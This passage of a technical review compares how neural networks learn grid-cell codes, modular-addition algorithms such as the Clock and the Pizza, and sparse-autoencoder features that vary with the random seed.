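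However, distance preservation does not guarantee hexagons. In *The Principle of Isomorphism*, Xu, Song and colleagues (2026) built a small feedforward network that forces the activity of 32 units onto a torus, the shape recorded in real grid modules. Its loss combines the distance term with a penalty, λ·(s − s₀)², that keeps the torus's size s near a chosen value s₀. Hexagonal maps appeared only at intermediate sizes. Small tori gave diffuse maps, and large ones gave maps closer to square lattices.

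Xu and colleagues conclude that path integration can explain the torus, given bounded activity, but that something else must select the hexagons. A recurrent version of the network that path-integrates reached the hexagonal range without any control on the size of the torus. So training may supply the missing condition, but it is not yet clear how.

### Predicting the next observation

A model from May 2026 starts even further from grid cells. Wang, Morris and colleagues (2026), in *A simple model of co-emergence of grid and place fields*, train a recurrent network to predict what a simulated animal will sense next. The loss is

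Loss = Σ ‖ô(t+1) − o(t+1)‖²

where o is the true observation and ô is the prediction. An observation has 1,024 channels, each varying smoothly and randomly across the arena. The network receives a version with some channels masked, together with the animal's speed and change of heading.

Half of the network's 2,048 units receive this input directly, and the rest receive signals only from other units. Each unit is permanently excitatory or inhibitory, a rule called Dale's law. To enforce it, Wang and colleagues write the weight from unit j to unit i as |M_ij|·s_j, where training changes M but not the sign s_j. They also fix all constant inputs, or biases, at zero and add noise that grows with a unit's activity.

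The main network developed 307 place-like units and 58 grid-like ones, using a grid-score threshold of 0.3. The grid-like units had a mean spacing of 25.6 cm, so about ten rows of firing fields fit into the 2.2-metre arena. This makes a real lattice easier to recognise than in the earlier networks, where only about three rows fitted. Over ten seeds, the networks averaged 299.4 ± 4.9 place-like units (mean ± standard deviation) and 30.0 ± 19.2 grid-like ones. The number of grid-like units therefore depends heavily on the seed, unlike the number of place-like units, and the main network's 58 is almost twice the average.

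Wang and colleagues also trained 1,000 configurations, covering ten values each of the activity's decay rate, the noise level and the fraction of masked channels. For this sweep they lowered the grid-score threshold to 0.1. In the main network, that change raises the number of units counted from 58 to 542, including units with locally triangular fields but no regular lattice across the arena. Smoothed noise can also have moderate grid scores, so the sweep is better evidence for periodic firing in general than for grid cells. Even with the lower threshold, grid-like units were more common at high noise and did not appear when too many channels were masked. The sweep only tested noise levels up to 0.45, while the main network used 0.8. Each configuration had one seed, so a difference between two neighbouring settings could be due to chance.

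Removing the fixed signs reduced the number of grid-like units from 58 to 3, and the rest had irregular or striped maps. This suggests that Dale's law matters, but Wang and colleagues report only one count for each version. A count of 3 is only about 1.4 standard deviations below the ten-seed average of 30, so the comparison needs more seeds. Allowing the network to learn its biases left no grid-like units, perhaps because a bias can hold activity down without inhibition from other units.

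Neither the training target nor the input contains grid cells, place cells or coordinates. The observations become less alike with distance, but they have no built-in inhibitory surround. Most of the grid-like units receive no direct input and do not feed the output layer, so Sorscher and colleagues' account of the output weights does not apply to them directly. However, grid-like units still appeared when Wang and colleagues removed the motion input. The network could infer both its movement and its location from successive observations. Its grids may therefore help it predict observations without resulting from path integration of self-motion.

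### Whether these losses are modellers' choices too

Modellers can still influence what a network learns when they replace a target with a loss. Researchers chose these losses knowing what grid cells look like, and the losses contain settings that affect the result. In the distance-preserving models, r sets the grid spacing, as the width of the target cells does in networks with a DoS target. In Dorrell and colleagues' model, ℓ and L define the band of useful frequencies, and σ helps determine the number of modules.

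The settings are easier to justify than the inhibitory surround, though, which recorded place cells lack. Any animal has a limited range and a limit to the detail it needs, and ℓ and L describe those limits. Dorrell and Whittington also answer the objection by pointing out that models give similar results when they express the same three requirements (accurate encoding of position, path integration and biological limits) in different mathematical forms. If grids depended on one arbitrary formula, changing it should usually remove them.

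This reply works well for the shared orientation of grid cells within a module. Aligned hexagonal grids appear in recurrent networks with centre-surround targets, recurrent networks with distance-preserving losses, and directly optimised codes with one matrix per movement. In the first two families, models with the same encoding loss but no path integration produce hexagonal maps with mixed orientations. Since path integration has the same effect under different losses, the modeller's choice of loss is unlikely to explain the alignment.

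The models' agreement on hexagonal maps is less independent than it looks, because centre-surround targets and distance losses both select a band of frequencies. There is hardly any independent agreement on multiple modules. Dorrell and Whittington know of only two models in which several aligned modules are the best solution, their own and Schaeffer and colleagues' self-supervised network, and both use the same nonlinear loss.

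The sweep's ReLU networks with coordinate targets are another difficulty, since they loosely met all three requirements but had no grids. The table of optimal codes suggests a possible reason, which is that grids offer no advantage when there are more units than positions. An accuracy of 10 cm in a 2.2-metre arena corresponds to roughly 22 × 22 = 484 distinct positions, and the networks typically had 1,024 units. The comparison is rough, since the table assumes a different loss and activity vectors of fixed length, but it shows that the three requirements need precise limits before they predict anything.

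There is also more reason to believe a model if it explains findings that were not used to define its objective. Dorrell and colleagues calculate that neighbouring modules should differ in orientation by a small angle, usually about 4 degrees, and find similar offsets in rat recordings from 2012. They also predict which grids should stay the same when a room changes shape. In a square room of side L, the best waves fit a whole number of times along a wall, so their wavelengths are L, L/2, L/3 and so on. Squashing one side to 2L/3 changes the best wavelengths in that direction to 2L/3, L/3 and so on. Grids with a wavelength of L/3 should therefore stay the same while many others change, and the 2012 recordings show this pattern. Both results explain existing data, and Dorrell and colleagues call their analysis of the angles rudimentary. The theory also predicts regular lattices in three dimensions,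 which recordings from animals do not show. Wang and colleagues' network matches these recordings better, because its fields are only locally ordered, as they are in flying bats.

No model yet reproduces all four properties of the grid code. The two models with several modules build movement into a changing weight matrix, so they cannot show how conjunctive cells carry velocity. Standard recurrent networks have an explicit velocity mechanism, but it relies on band-like units, and the networks usually have only one module. Wang and colleagues' network also has a single module.

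The constraints needed to produce grid cells also differ between models. Nonnegative firing is essential in Dorrell and colleagues' model, partly because without it the activity could be rotated, changing the maps without worsening the objective. Gao and colleagues, however, obtained grids without it. Dorrell and colleagues suspect, but are unsure, that that model's requirement of equal scaling in every direction takes its place. Pettersen and colleagues' distance loss gives hexagons when the capacity term uses the sum of activities but not when it uses the sum of their squares, and Dorrell and Whittington describe the reason as an open mathematical puzzle.

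## Whether modular-addition networks learn one algorithm or several

In the grid-cell studies, researchers who changed the architecture often also changed the target, objective or optimiser, so the architecture's effect is hard to isolate. It is easier to isolate in modular addition, because researchers can change the network while keeping the task and the form of the answer fixed. Since 2023 they have disagreed about whether the resulting networks all learn the same algorithm.

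Adding modulo p means adding two whole numbers and taking the remainder after dividing by p. On a clock face, where p is 12, 11 + 2 = 1. The network receives two numbers, a and b, each from 0 to p − 1. It outputs a score, called a logit, for every candidate answer c, and the candidate with the highest logit is its answer.

Each number enters the network as an arbitrary label, with nothing to indicate that 4 comes between 3 and 5. The network learns an embedding for each number, a list of values that represents it in later calculations. After training, these embeddings often lie on circles. On one circle, the number a sits at

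E(a) = (cos(wa), sin(wa)), where w = 2πk/p

The whole number k is the circle's frequency. If k is 1, consecutive numbers are neighbours on the circle, and if k is 5, each number is five places further round than the one before. A network usually has several circles with different frequencies.

### The Clock algorithm

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) worked out how one such network adds modulo 113. It was a small transformer, the architecture behind current language models. Its attention layer combines information from the two numbers, using weights that depend on those numbers, and is followed by a layer of 512 ReLU units. The network trained on 30% of all pairs and memorised them quickly, but it began to answer the other pairs correctly only after about 10,000 passes through the training data, a delay known as grokking.

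Researchers now call the algorithm that Nanda and colleagues described the Clock:

1. Place a and b on a circle.
2. Add their angles, using the identities cos(w(a+b)) = cos(wa)·cos(wb) − sin(wa)·sin(wb) and sin(w(a+b)) = sin(wa)·cos(wb) + cos(wa)·sin(wb).
3. Give each candidate c the logit cos(w(a+b−c)), and add up these logits over all the circles.

The cosine reaches its maximum of 1 only when c is the correct answer. But with a single circle, the highest-scoring wrong answer still gets 0.998 when p is 113. Using several frequencies widens the margin, because a wrong answer close to the right one on one circle is usually far from it on another.

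The network used five frequencies, and a weighted sum of the corresponding cosines explained 95% of the variance in its logits. Removing any one of these frequencies from the logits made the network perform much worse, while removing everything except these five reduced its error measure by 70%.

### The Pizza algorithm

The second step of the Clock multiplies a function of a by a function of b. An attention layer can do this because its weights depend on the inputs. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, tested what happens without that ability. They trained a standard one-layer transformer to add modulo 59, and another with constant attention weights, so its attention layer could only add the two embeddings. Both networks learned circles, but the one with constant attention used them differently.

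It worked with the midpoint between the two embeddings:

½·(E(a) + E(b)) = cos(w(a−b)/2) · (cos(w(a+b)/2), sin(w(a+b)/2))

All pairs with the same sum have midpoints on a single line through the centre of the circle. These lines divide the disc into slices, which is why Zhong and colleagues called the algorithm the Pizza. The line's angle is half the angle of the answer, so the network has to double it. ReLU units can do this approximately, since |cos t| − |sin t| is close to cos 2t and two ReLU units can produce an absolute value. The logit for candidate c is then

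|cos(w(a−b)/2)| · cos(w(a+b−c))

Take 2 + 11 modulo 12, with k = 1. The two numbers sit at 60 and 330 degrees.

| | Clock | Pizza |
|---|---|---|
| Combined point | (0.866, 0.500) | (0.683, 0.183) |
| Its angle | 30° | 15°, which doubles to 30° |
| Logit for 1, the correct answer | 1 | 0.71 |
| Logit for 0 and for 2 | 0.87 | 0.61 |

Both algorithms choose 1, which sits at 30 degrees. The Pizza's lead is smaller because its midpoint is closer to the centre.

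When two inputs are opposite each other on the circle, the Pizza algorithm gives the correct answer no lead over the others. With p = 12, for example, the midpoint of 0 and 6 is the centre of the circle, and so is the midpoint of 1 and 7. The correct answers are 6 and 8, but the algorithm receives the same point for both pairs, and the factor |cos(w(a−b)/2)| makes every logit zero. If p is odd, no two numbers are exactly opposite, but some are close. For p = 59 and k = 1, the factor is only 0.027 for numbers 29 apart.

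Using several circles solves this problem, because numbers that are nearly opposite at one frequency can be close together at another. When Zhong and colleagues cut the constant-attention network's embeddings down to a single circle, its accuracy fell to 32.8%, and it failed completely at particular values of a − b. With three circles, its accuracy was 91.4%, and the standard transformer's was 100%.

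### How Zhong and colleagues told them apart

The Pizza's logits depend only on the sum of the two embeddings, so the same small change to either embedding has the same effect. In the Clock, the effect of changing one embedding depends on the other. Zhong and colleagues therefore calculated how each logit responds to changes in E(a) and in E(b). They call the average similarity of the two responses gradient symmetricity, and it was 99.37% for the constant-attention network and 33.36% for the standard one.

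A second measure, distance irrelevance, uses only the logits of correct answers. It is the average standard deviation of these logits among input pairs with the same distance, a − b, divided by their standard deviation over all pairs. A low value means that distance largely determines the logit, as in the Pizza. The constant-attention network scored 0.17 and the standard one 0.85. An ideal Clock gives every correct answer the same logit, so a real Clock's score depends on how its deviations from that ideal are distributed across pairs.

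Zhong and colleagues also fitted both logit formulas to the constant-attention network, one circle at a time. The Pizza formula explained about 99.2% of the variance, and the Clock formula about 75.5%. The Clock figure is high even though it is the wrong algorithm because the two formulas differ only by a factor that is never negative. Averaged over all distances, the Clock formula explains (2/π)² ÷ ½, or about 81%, of the variance in exact Pizza logits. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) reports the same 81% when either formula is fitted to artificial logits generated by the other, and warns that explained variance alone does not separate the two algorithms. The networks in that paper, trained to add modulo 31 with several different learning rules, all had a distance irrelevance between 0.976 and 0.990, far from the Pizza's range.

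Zhong and colleagues blended learned and constant attention in varying proportions to see what determines which algorithm a network learns. Networks mostly learned the Pizza when the share of learned attention was low, and the Clock above a fairly sharp threshold, which was higher in wider networks. They suggest that extra width strengthens the ordinary layers more than it strengthens attention. With a width of 1,024 and fully learned attention, they obtained a Pizza after several tries, so learned attention makes a Clock possible but does not guarantee one.

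These results cover only networks with clearly circular embeddings, so the question of whether the Clock and the Pizza are the same concerns a minority of the networks Zhong and colleagues studied. Of the one-layer transformers, 34% met the standard for circularity, as did 6% to 12% of those with two to four layers. Some of the others had embeddings that formed lines or three-dimensional curves, which they left for later study. The standard may also have excluded some circular networks, because it requires each of the first four principal components to follow a single frequency, and PCA can mix two circles of similar size.

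### Matrices or cosets

A similar dispute arose over other groups. A group is a set of elements with a rule for combining any two of them, such as the numbers 0 to p − 1 under modular addition. Another group, S5, consists of the 120 ways to reorder five items, where combining two reorderings means doing one after the other.

Chughtai and colleagues proposed one algorithm for all finite groups. It uses representations, which assign a matrix ρ(a) to each element so that ρ(a)·ρ(b) = ρ(ab). The network stores the matrices for its two inputs and multiplies them. The logit for each candidate c is the sum of the diagonal entries of ρ(abc⁻¹), which is largest when c = ab because ρ(abc⁻¹) is then the identity matrix. For modular addition, the matrices are rotations and the sum is 2·cos(w(a+b−c)), so the Clock is a special case of this algorithm.

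Chughtai and colleagues found this structure in networks trained on seven groups, with two architectures and four seeds for each. The representations a network learned varied with the seed. The researchers concluded that weak universality holds for these tasks but strong universality does not.

Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, used the same architecture on S5 and on S6, the reorderings of six items, and reached a different conclusion. The input to almost every unit took only a few distinct values, and each value corresponded to a coset. One coset in S5, for example, is the set of all reorderings that move the item in place 5 to place 1.

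One of their examples shows how a unit can use cosets. Suppose the reordering that acts first moves the item in place 5 to place j, and the other moves the item in place i to place 1. Together they move the item in place 5 to place 1 only if i = j. The unit receives one input of 4, 2, 0, −2 or −4 as i goes from 1 to 5, and another of −4, −2, 0, 2 or 4 as j goes from 1 to 5. If i = j, the inputs cancel, and both this unit and a partner with reversed signs are inactive. Otherwise, one of the two becomes active. There are 25 such combinations of starting and finishing places, and together they identify the product.

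In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) reconciled these two accounts by finding structure missing from both. In the four-dimensional representation of S5 that these networks most often use, each matrix rearranges five evenly spaced points on a sphere. A unit that measures where one of these points ends up can therefore take at most five values. All the rearrangements that send the point to the same place form a coset. The matrices explain which patterns the weights contain, and the five points explain why the units' inputs take so few values.

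Wu and colleagues also tested how much their explanation accounts for by turning it into a program that calculates a lower bound on a network's accuracy from its weights. The simplest such program tries every input, which requires no understanding of the network. A good explanation should make the calculation faster without lowering the bound much. For S5, their program ran three times as fast as trying every input and guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks. For the other 55%, the explanation may be incomplete or the bound may be too loose. They could not obtain any useful bound from the earlier explanations alone.

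They call their result a step towards unifying the two accounts, while *Sequential Group Composition* (2026) credits them with unifying the two formalisms. *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (2026) is another theoretical study, of how such representations form when a network trains on the complete table of products for any finite group. Because training covers every pair, the analysis does not address how the network generalises to new pairs.

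### An approximate Chinese Remainder algorithm

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) argue in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* that the variety in modular addition is also superficial. They describe Clocks, Pizzas and simpler feedforward networks as versions of one approximate Chinese Remainder algorithm.

The Chinese Remainder Theorem lets one recover a number from its remainders. Suppose an answer modulo 15 leaves remainder 2 when divided by 3, and remainder 4 when divided by 5. The first fact narrows it down to 2, 5, 8, 11 or 14, and the second to 4, 9 or 14, so the answer is 14. Each list of possibilities is a coset.

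A prime modulus such as 59 has no factors other than 1 and itself, so McCracken and colleagues replace cosets with approximate cosets, which are sets of numbers that a unit responds to similarly. For example, modulo 11, a wave of frequency 3 peaks at 0. Its next highest values are at 4 and 7, because a step of 4 in either direction ends one eleventh of a cycle from a peak. A unit tuned to this wave responds most to 0, 4 and 7, and units with other frequencies respond to other sets. The correct answer is the number common to all these sets.

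This scheme needs few frequencies. McCracken and colleagues prove that with m frequencies chosen at random, the correct answer beats every wrong one by more than δm with probability at least ρ, provided that

m > [2·ln n − 2·ln(2 − 2ρ)] / [ln(π/δ) − 1]

where n is the modulus. For δ = 0.1 and ρ = 0.9, five frequencies are enough when n is 59, and nine when it is 5,900. The requirement grows with the logarithm of n. The number of frequencies in the trained networks fitted a logarithmic curve closely over a wide range of moduli, both prime and composite.

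The researchers tested their description of the first-layer units by replacing those units with simple waves, and the networks kept their accuracy across many training settings. With a modulus of 66, which is not prime, the networks tended to learn frequencies that produce exact cosets.

Architecture still has a large effect on how many frequencies a network uses. Networks with one hidden layer and no learned embeddings use all of the roughly n/2 available frequencies (29 when n is 59). Adding learned embeddings or a second hidden layer reduces this to a handful. McCracken and colleagues were the first to show how to produce this change, and they say they do not know why it happens.

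They define an abstract algorithm as a template that allows different implementations, and accept that Clock and Pizza circuits may implement the same one in very different ways. A later paper by some of the same researchers makes a stronger claim.

### Disc or torus

Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations*, argue that the networks called Clocks and Pizzas do not have different circuits at all. They start from the total input to a first-layer unit before the ReLU, which they model as

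cos(wa + φ) + cos(wb + ψ)

The phases φ and ψ determine which values of a and b excite the unit most. Their theorem concerns all the units that share a frequency. If every unit has φ = ψ, the expression becomes

(cos wa + cos wb)·cos φ − (sin wa + sin wb)·sin φ

All the units are then mixtures of the same two quantities, the coordinates of E(a) + E(b), and the population's activity fills a disc, as in the Pizza. If φ and ψ vary independently, the units mix four quantities, cos wa, sin wa, cos wb and sin wb. The activity then forms a torus, because a and b each move around their own circle. Neither case allows a Clock at this stage, since a Clock needs cos(w(a+b)).

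The phases also affect the logits. Suppose a frequency has many units with evenly spread phases, and each unit's output weight for candidate c is cos(wc + φ + ψ). If φ and ψ are independent, the units' combined output is proportional to cos(w(a+b−c)), which is the Clock's logit formula. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) proves that networks built this way give the correct answer with a probability that approaches 1 as the number of units grows. If φ and ψ are equal, the output keeps the factor |cos(w(a−b)/2)|, which gives the Pizza's formula. A network can therefore produce Clock-like logits even if its attention layer does no multiplication, or if it has no attention layer.

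The phase calculation helps to explain how the architecture influences the result. If a network adds the two embeddings before its first layer of units, each unit applies the same weights to both numbers, so its phases for a and b must be equal. If the network joins the embeddings end to end, each unit has separate weights for a and b, and its phases can differ. Zhong and colleagues had already noticed that joining the embeddings gave "radically different" behaviour, with the very high distance irrelevance that the phase calculation predicts.

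Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues compared four architectures trained on addition modulo 59: feedforward networks that add the embeddings, feedforward networks that concatenate them, and transformers with constant or learned attention. They first examined individual networks, including a Pizza and a Clock that Zhong and colleagues had released. For one frequency in each network, two principal components explained more than 99% of the variance in the Pizza, the Clock and the network that adds embeddings. The network that concatenates them needed four components, each explaining about 25%.

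They then trained many one-layer networks and recorded which pair (a, b) activated each unit most strongly. The main text describes 703 networks drawn from the four architectures, but two appendices specify 703 of each, or 2,812 in total. The appendices are more explicit, so 703 is probably the count per architecture.

The table gives the distances between the resulting distributions, and between the distributions for the two measures that Zhong and colleagues introduced. A distance of zero means that two architectures produce the same distribution. Values can be compared only within a column.

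| Architectures compared | Pair that excites each unit most | Gradient symmetricity | Distance irrelevance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant and learned attention | 0.034 | 0.775 | 0.208 |
| Added embeddings and constant attention | 0.097 | 1.273 | 0.753 |
| Added embeddings and learned attention | 0.124 | 0.969 | 0.708 |
| Constant attention and joined embeddings | 0.199 | 1.350 | 1.226 |
| Learned attention and joined embeddings | 0.172 | 1.236 | 1.099 |
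| Added and joined embeddings | 0.289 | 1.347 | 1.249 |

By the first measure, the two kinds of transformer are very similar, and the networks with joined embeddings differ from the others. A separate analysis, with 100 seeds per model, counted the holes in the shape of each population's activity. In the first layer, it found mostly discs for the transformers and the networks that add embeddings, and tori for those that join them.

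On gradient symmetricity, however, the distance between the two kinds of transformer is 0.775, more than half the largest distance in that column. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues correctly stress that neither of the older measures always separates the two, but a measure can show a real difference between populations that overlap. They also report that a few units in the learned-attention transformers respond directly to a + b, and describe attention as a weak nonlinearity. This is a small amount of the multiplication the Clock requires. The two kinds of transformer were also trained with different learning rates and weight penalties, so attention may not be the only cause of the differences.

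The first-layer results are consistent with part of the original Clock account. Nanda and colleagues found cos(w(a+b)) in the activity of units after the ReLU, while the phase theorem describes the units' input before the ReLU. A ReLU layer can produce that term from either a disc or a torus.

If the input were an exact disc and the units had no biases, the logits would have to contain the Pizza's distance factor. But Zhong and colleagues found little sign of this factor in their Clock, possibly because of the biases or the few units that respond to a + b. Measuring the first-layer shape and the logits in the same set of networks would help to identify the cause.

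### Why the embeddings form circles

The Clock, the disc and the torus share a circular embedding, which recent work tries to derive from the task. Hwang and Park (2026), in *Intrinsic Task Symmetry Drives Generalization in Algorithmic Tasks*, start from the facts that a + b = b + a and (a + b) + c = a + (b + c). They measured how far networks violated such symmetries during training. In 20 runs per task, networks reached perfect test accuracy once the violation fell below a characteristic level. The embeddings settled into a clear geometric shape only later.

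Nanda and colleagues had attributed the circuit's formation largely to weight decay, but Hwang and Park found that a two-layer network trained on 80% of the pairs generalised without weight decay. They argue that the symmetries determine the shape and that weight decay mainly simplifies it.

Their mathematical argument shows that embeddings with both properties form a closed helix, which looks like a circle in each pair of principal components. However, it assumes that the numbers lie along a continuous closed loop, and the symmetries then determine how that loop winds through the higher-dimensional space. Zhong and colleagues found lines and curves in networks that also add correctly, so the symmetries of addition are not enough to guarantee a circle.

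There is other evidence that the task strongly influences the representations networks learn. Classifiers often develop neural collapse, in which the output weights for the different answers are equally far apart. With P possible answers, this takes P − 1 dimensions. *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) points out that modular-addition networks instead arrange their answers in circles, which keep the cyclic order of the numbers.

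The exact shape of the waves is less constrained. *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* (2026) builds three kinds of network with joined inputs, using cosine waves, square waves or one of each. It proves that all three reach perfect accuracy as the number of units grows.

### A shared algorithm or a coarser description

Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues conclude that the Clock and the Pizza are no longer evidence against universality, because all four architectures compute the same map from a torus to a circle. The disc is consistent with this because it is a flattened projection of the torus.

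Part of this conclusion follows from the task. If a and b each lie on a circle, the pairs form a torus. If the answers also lie on a circle, any network that adds correctly maps a torus to a circle, whatever steps it takes. The claim therefore implies that the networks have circular embeddings and give correct answers, but not that they compute the answers in the same way. The phase theorem is more informative because it predicts the shape that appears between the input and the answer, which differs between architectures.

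The task also does not require the approximate Chinese Remainder algorithm. A correct network could have used many frequencies or units that were not waves, and the networks without learned embeddings do use many frequencies. Those with learned embeddings use a logarithmic number, as predicted. On this evidence, networks with learned embeddings share a general strategy, but how they combine the two numbers depends on the architecture.

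Wu and colleagues' work on S5 gives a useful standard for judging a unification. They joined two accounts by adding detail, and the combined account supported guarantees that neither original could. To apply the same test here, someone would have to write the shared algorithm as a program that guarantees accuracy for all four architectures. If that program did as well as separate programs for discs and tori, the shared description would have captured what matters for accuracy. If it gave useful guarantees only after someone specified the phases, the description would have left out part of the algorithm. Yip and colleagues (2024) have taken a step in this direction by treating the sum over ReLU units as numerical integration, which let them quickly bound a modular-addition network's error.

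Interventions could also test whether the networks learn one algorithm or several. One could fix a Clock network's attention weights at their average values, which would remove any multiplication that attention performs. If the network stayed accurate, it would not need the multiplication that was supposed to distinguish it from a Pizza. One could also keep only one circle in each network and compare the networks' mistakes. Zhong and colleagues found that their Pizza failed when the two numbers were nearly opposite each other on the circle, whereas their Clock's accuracy did not depend on the distance between them. A description that treats the two networks as the same cannot predict this difference.

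Whether that loss matters depends on the purpose of the description. A modular-addition network has only p² possible inputs, so two networks that answer all of them correctly behave identically unless someone damages them. Most tasks have too many possible inputs to check them all. *Math for AI safety* (2026) notes that two networks with equally low training loss can behave differently on unfamiliar inputs, depending on which algorithm each has learned. A description that merges those algorithms would then leave out the difference a safety researcher needs to find.

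McCracken and colleagues conjecture that networks trained on any group will learn cosets or approximate cosets. So far the evidence comes mainly from modular addition and permutations, which they regard as the least and most structured kinds of group. Training networks on groups between these extremes would test whether the coset description correctly predicts what networks learn in cases it was not built to explain.

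## Features that change with the random seed

In the grid-cell and modular-addition studies, differences between seeds are differences between the networks being studied. Some interpretability tools are also trained networks, with their own seeds. The sparse autoencoder, a tool widely used on language models, is a second network trained to reconstruct a model's activations as a combination of a few directions, called features. Two autoencoders trained on the same model can find different features just because their seeds differ.

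Most of the evidence so far concerns whether the tool gives the same result when run twice on one model. Whether two trained models contain the same features is a separate question.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

Single units in a language model often respond to several unrelated things. One proposed explanation is that the model represents more features than it has units, by giving each feature its own direction in the space of activations and using only a few features at a time. A sparse autoencoder tries to recover those directions. Researchers record the activations x at one layer while the model reads a large body of text, and then train this network on them:

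z = ReLU(W_enc·x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec·z + b_dec

The first line is the encoder. Its output z usually has many more entries than x, and each entry zⱼ is the strength of one feature. The second line, the decoder, rebuilds the activations by adding up the features' directions, which are the columns of W_dec. Researchers usually fix the length of each direction at 1 and call the full set a dictionary. The standard loss is

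Loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ·Σⱼ zⱼ

The first term measures the reconstruction error. The second penalises total feature activity, which pushes most entries of z to zero, and λ sets the balance between the two. A TopK autoencoder drops the penalty and instead sets all but the k largest entries of z to zero.

Neither version of the loss includes a term for meaning or for how the language model uses its activations. Very different dictionaries can have similarly low losses, and the initial weights affect which one training reaches.

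### Matching features between two runs

The order of the features in a dictionary is arbitrary, so researchers must match the features of two runs before comparing them. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, measured the cosine similarity between feature directions, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. They then used the Hungarian algorithm to pair each feature with exactly one partner so that the total similarity was as large as possible.

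Suppose the activations have only two dimensions and each run learns three features. Run A's directions point at 0, 30 and 110 degrees, and run B's at 10, 100 and 160 degrees. The similarities are the cosines of the angles between them:

| | B1 (10°) | B2 (100°) | B3 (160°) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 (0°) | 0.98 | −0.17 | −0.94 |
| A2 (30°) | 0.94 | 0.34 | −0.64 |
| A3 (110°) | −0.17 | 0.98 | 0.64 |

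The best one-to-one assignment pairs A1 with B1, A2 with B2 and A3 with B3, for a total similarity of 1.97. If a shared feature needs a similarity of at least 0.7, only A1 is shared. But if we match each feature to its nearest neighbour and allow repeats, all three of run A's features have a close match.

The matching rule matters much less for real autoencoders. In hundreds of dimensions, unrelated directions have similarities near zero, so breaking up a good pair rarely improves the overall assignment. Paulo and Belrose's figures barely changed when they used nearest neighbours instead.

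Their full definition of a shared feature is stricter than the one in this example. They matched the decoder directions and, separately, the encoder weights, which determine what a feature responds to. They counted a feature as shared only if both matchings gave it the same partner and both similarities were at least 0.7.

### How many features recur

Paulo and Belrose first trained two TopK autoencoders, each with about 33,000 features, on one layer of Pythia 160M, a small open language model. Both processed the same 8 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) in the same order, but they shared only 42% of their features. Autoencoders with 131,000 features on a layer of the larger Llama 3 8B shared about 30%.

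Training with more seeds recovered some of the missing features, but not all. Across nine autoencoders trained on Pythia, about 35% of the features in any one had no counterpart in the other eight. Many of these unmatched features still had clear interpretations. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, but the feature paired with it in another run was almost unrelated (similarity 0.10). A single run can therefore miss features that researchers would find meaningful.

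Agreement was higher with longer training, and lower with larger dictionaries or more active features per token. It was also lower for TopK autoencoders than for those trained with the activity penalty, even at the same sparsity.

Because every run used the same language model, these percentages measure how repeatable autoencoder training is. If two autoencoders trained on one model share only 42% of their features, a similar overlap between autoencoders trained on two different models is no evidence that the models differ. Researchers would need several autoencoders per model to separate differences between models from differences between training runs.

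Sharing a seed can cause the opposite error. Balagansky and colleagues (2024) matched features between neighbouring layers of Google's Gemma 2 models, using published autoencoders. Paulo and Belrose later learned from DeepMind that the autoencoders had all started from the same seed, and they suspect that the matches depend on the shared seed.

### Whether TopK is the less stable kind

Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, reached a more optimistic conclusion about TopK. They measured the average similarity between matched decoder directions:

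PW-MCC = (1/n)·Σᵢ |cos(aᵢ, a′ᵢ)|

where aᵢ and a′ᵢ are the i-th matched pair of n. On Pythia 160M, TopK autoencoders scored about 0.80, and TopK and a close variant had the highest scores of the seven types tested.

The 0.80 is an average similarity, not the share of features that recur, and it is calculated without the encoder. Song and colleagues chose the settings that gave each type of autoencoder its highest consistency. Their penalty-trained autoencoders had more features that hardly ever fired, which lowered the average. For TopK, average similarity rose from 0.51 among the features that fired least often to 0.96 among those that fired most often.

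Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, compared several types on the same layer of GPT-2, each with 16,384 features. They called a feature stable if it reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs and unstable if it reappeared in at most 5%.

| Autoencoder | Active features per token | Variance explained | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
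| ReLU with activity penalty | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| ReLU with activity penalty | 91 | 85.6% | 76.4% | 0.6% |
| TopK | 32 | 86.2% | 61.9% | 5.3% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |
| JumpReLU (a learned threshold for each feature) | 58 | 88.4% | 62.0% | 3.4% |

These results support Paulo and Belrose's ranking. Gerasimov and colleagues describe a trade-off in which the ReLU version is more stable but reconstructs the activations less accurately. However, the versions in the second and third rows explain almost the same share of the variance, and the ReLU version is still clearly more stable. Worse reconstruction therefore can't fully explain its greater stability.

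### What stable and unstable features contribute

For their main analysis, Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 TopK autoencoders on GPT-2 that differed only in seed. For each feature i in one run, they counted how many of the other 95 runs contained a feature with a decoder similarity of at least 0.7:

p̂ᵢ = (number of runs with a match) / 95

A stable feature therefore had a match in at least 91 runs, and an unstable one in at most 4. Most features were near the top or bottom of the scale, and the average was about 0.75.

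Gerasimov and colleagues then removed features from the reconstruction. Unstable features fire on 0.18% of tokens and stable ones on 0.44%, so the researchers removed four times as many unstable features to compensate. Removing the unstable features still did much less damage, both to the reconstruction and to GPT-2's predictions of the next token. The automatically generated explanations also differed: the word "substring" appeared in 39% of explanations for unstable features and 11% for stable ones, while "phrase" appeared in 4% for unstable features and 32% for stable ones. Unstable features thus tended to respond to fragments of spelling, and stable ones more often to how words are used.

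Unstable features may still reflect something in the model. In the two-dimensional example, the runs have different features, but both sets lie in the same plane. Gerasimov and colleagues tested whether this happens in GPT-2. They identified the subspace formed by the main dimensions of one run's unstable features and measured how much of another run's unstable features lay within it. The subspace captured them nearly as well as it captured the first run's own features, so it recurs across runs even though the individual directions change.

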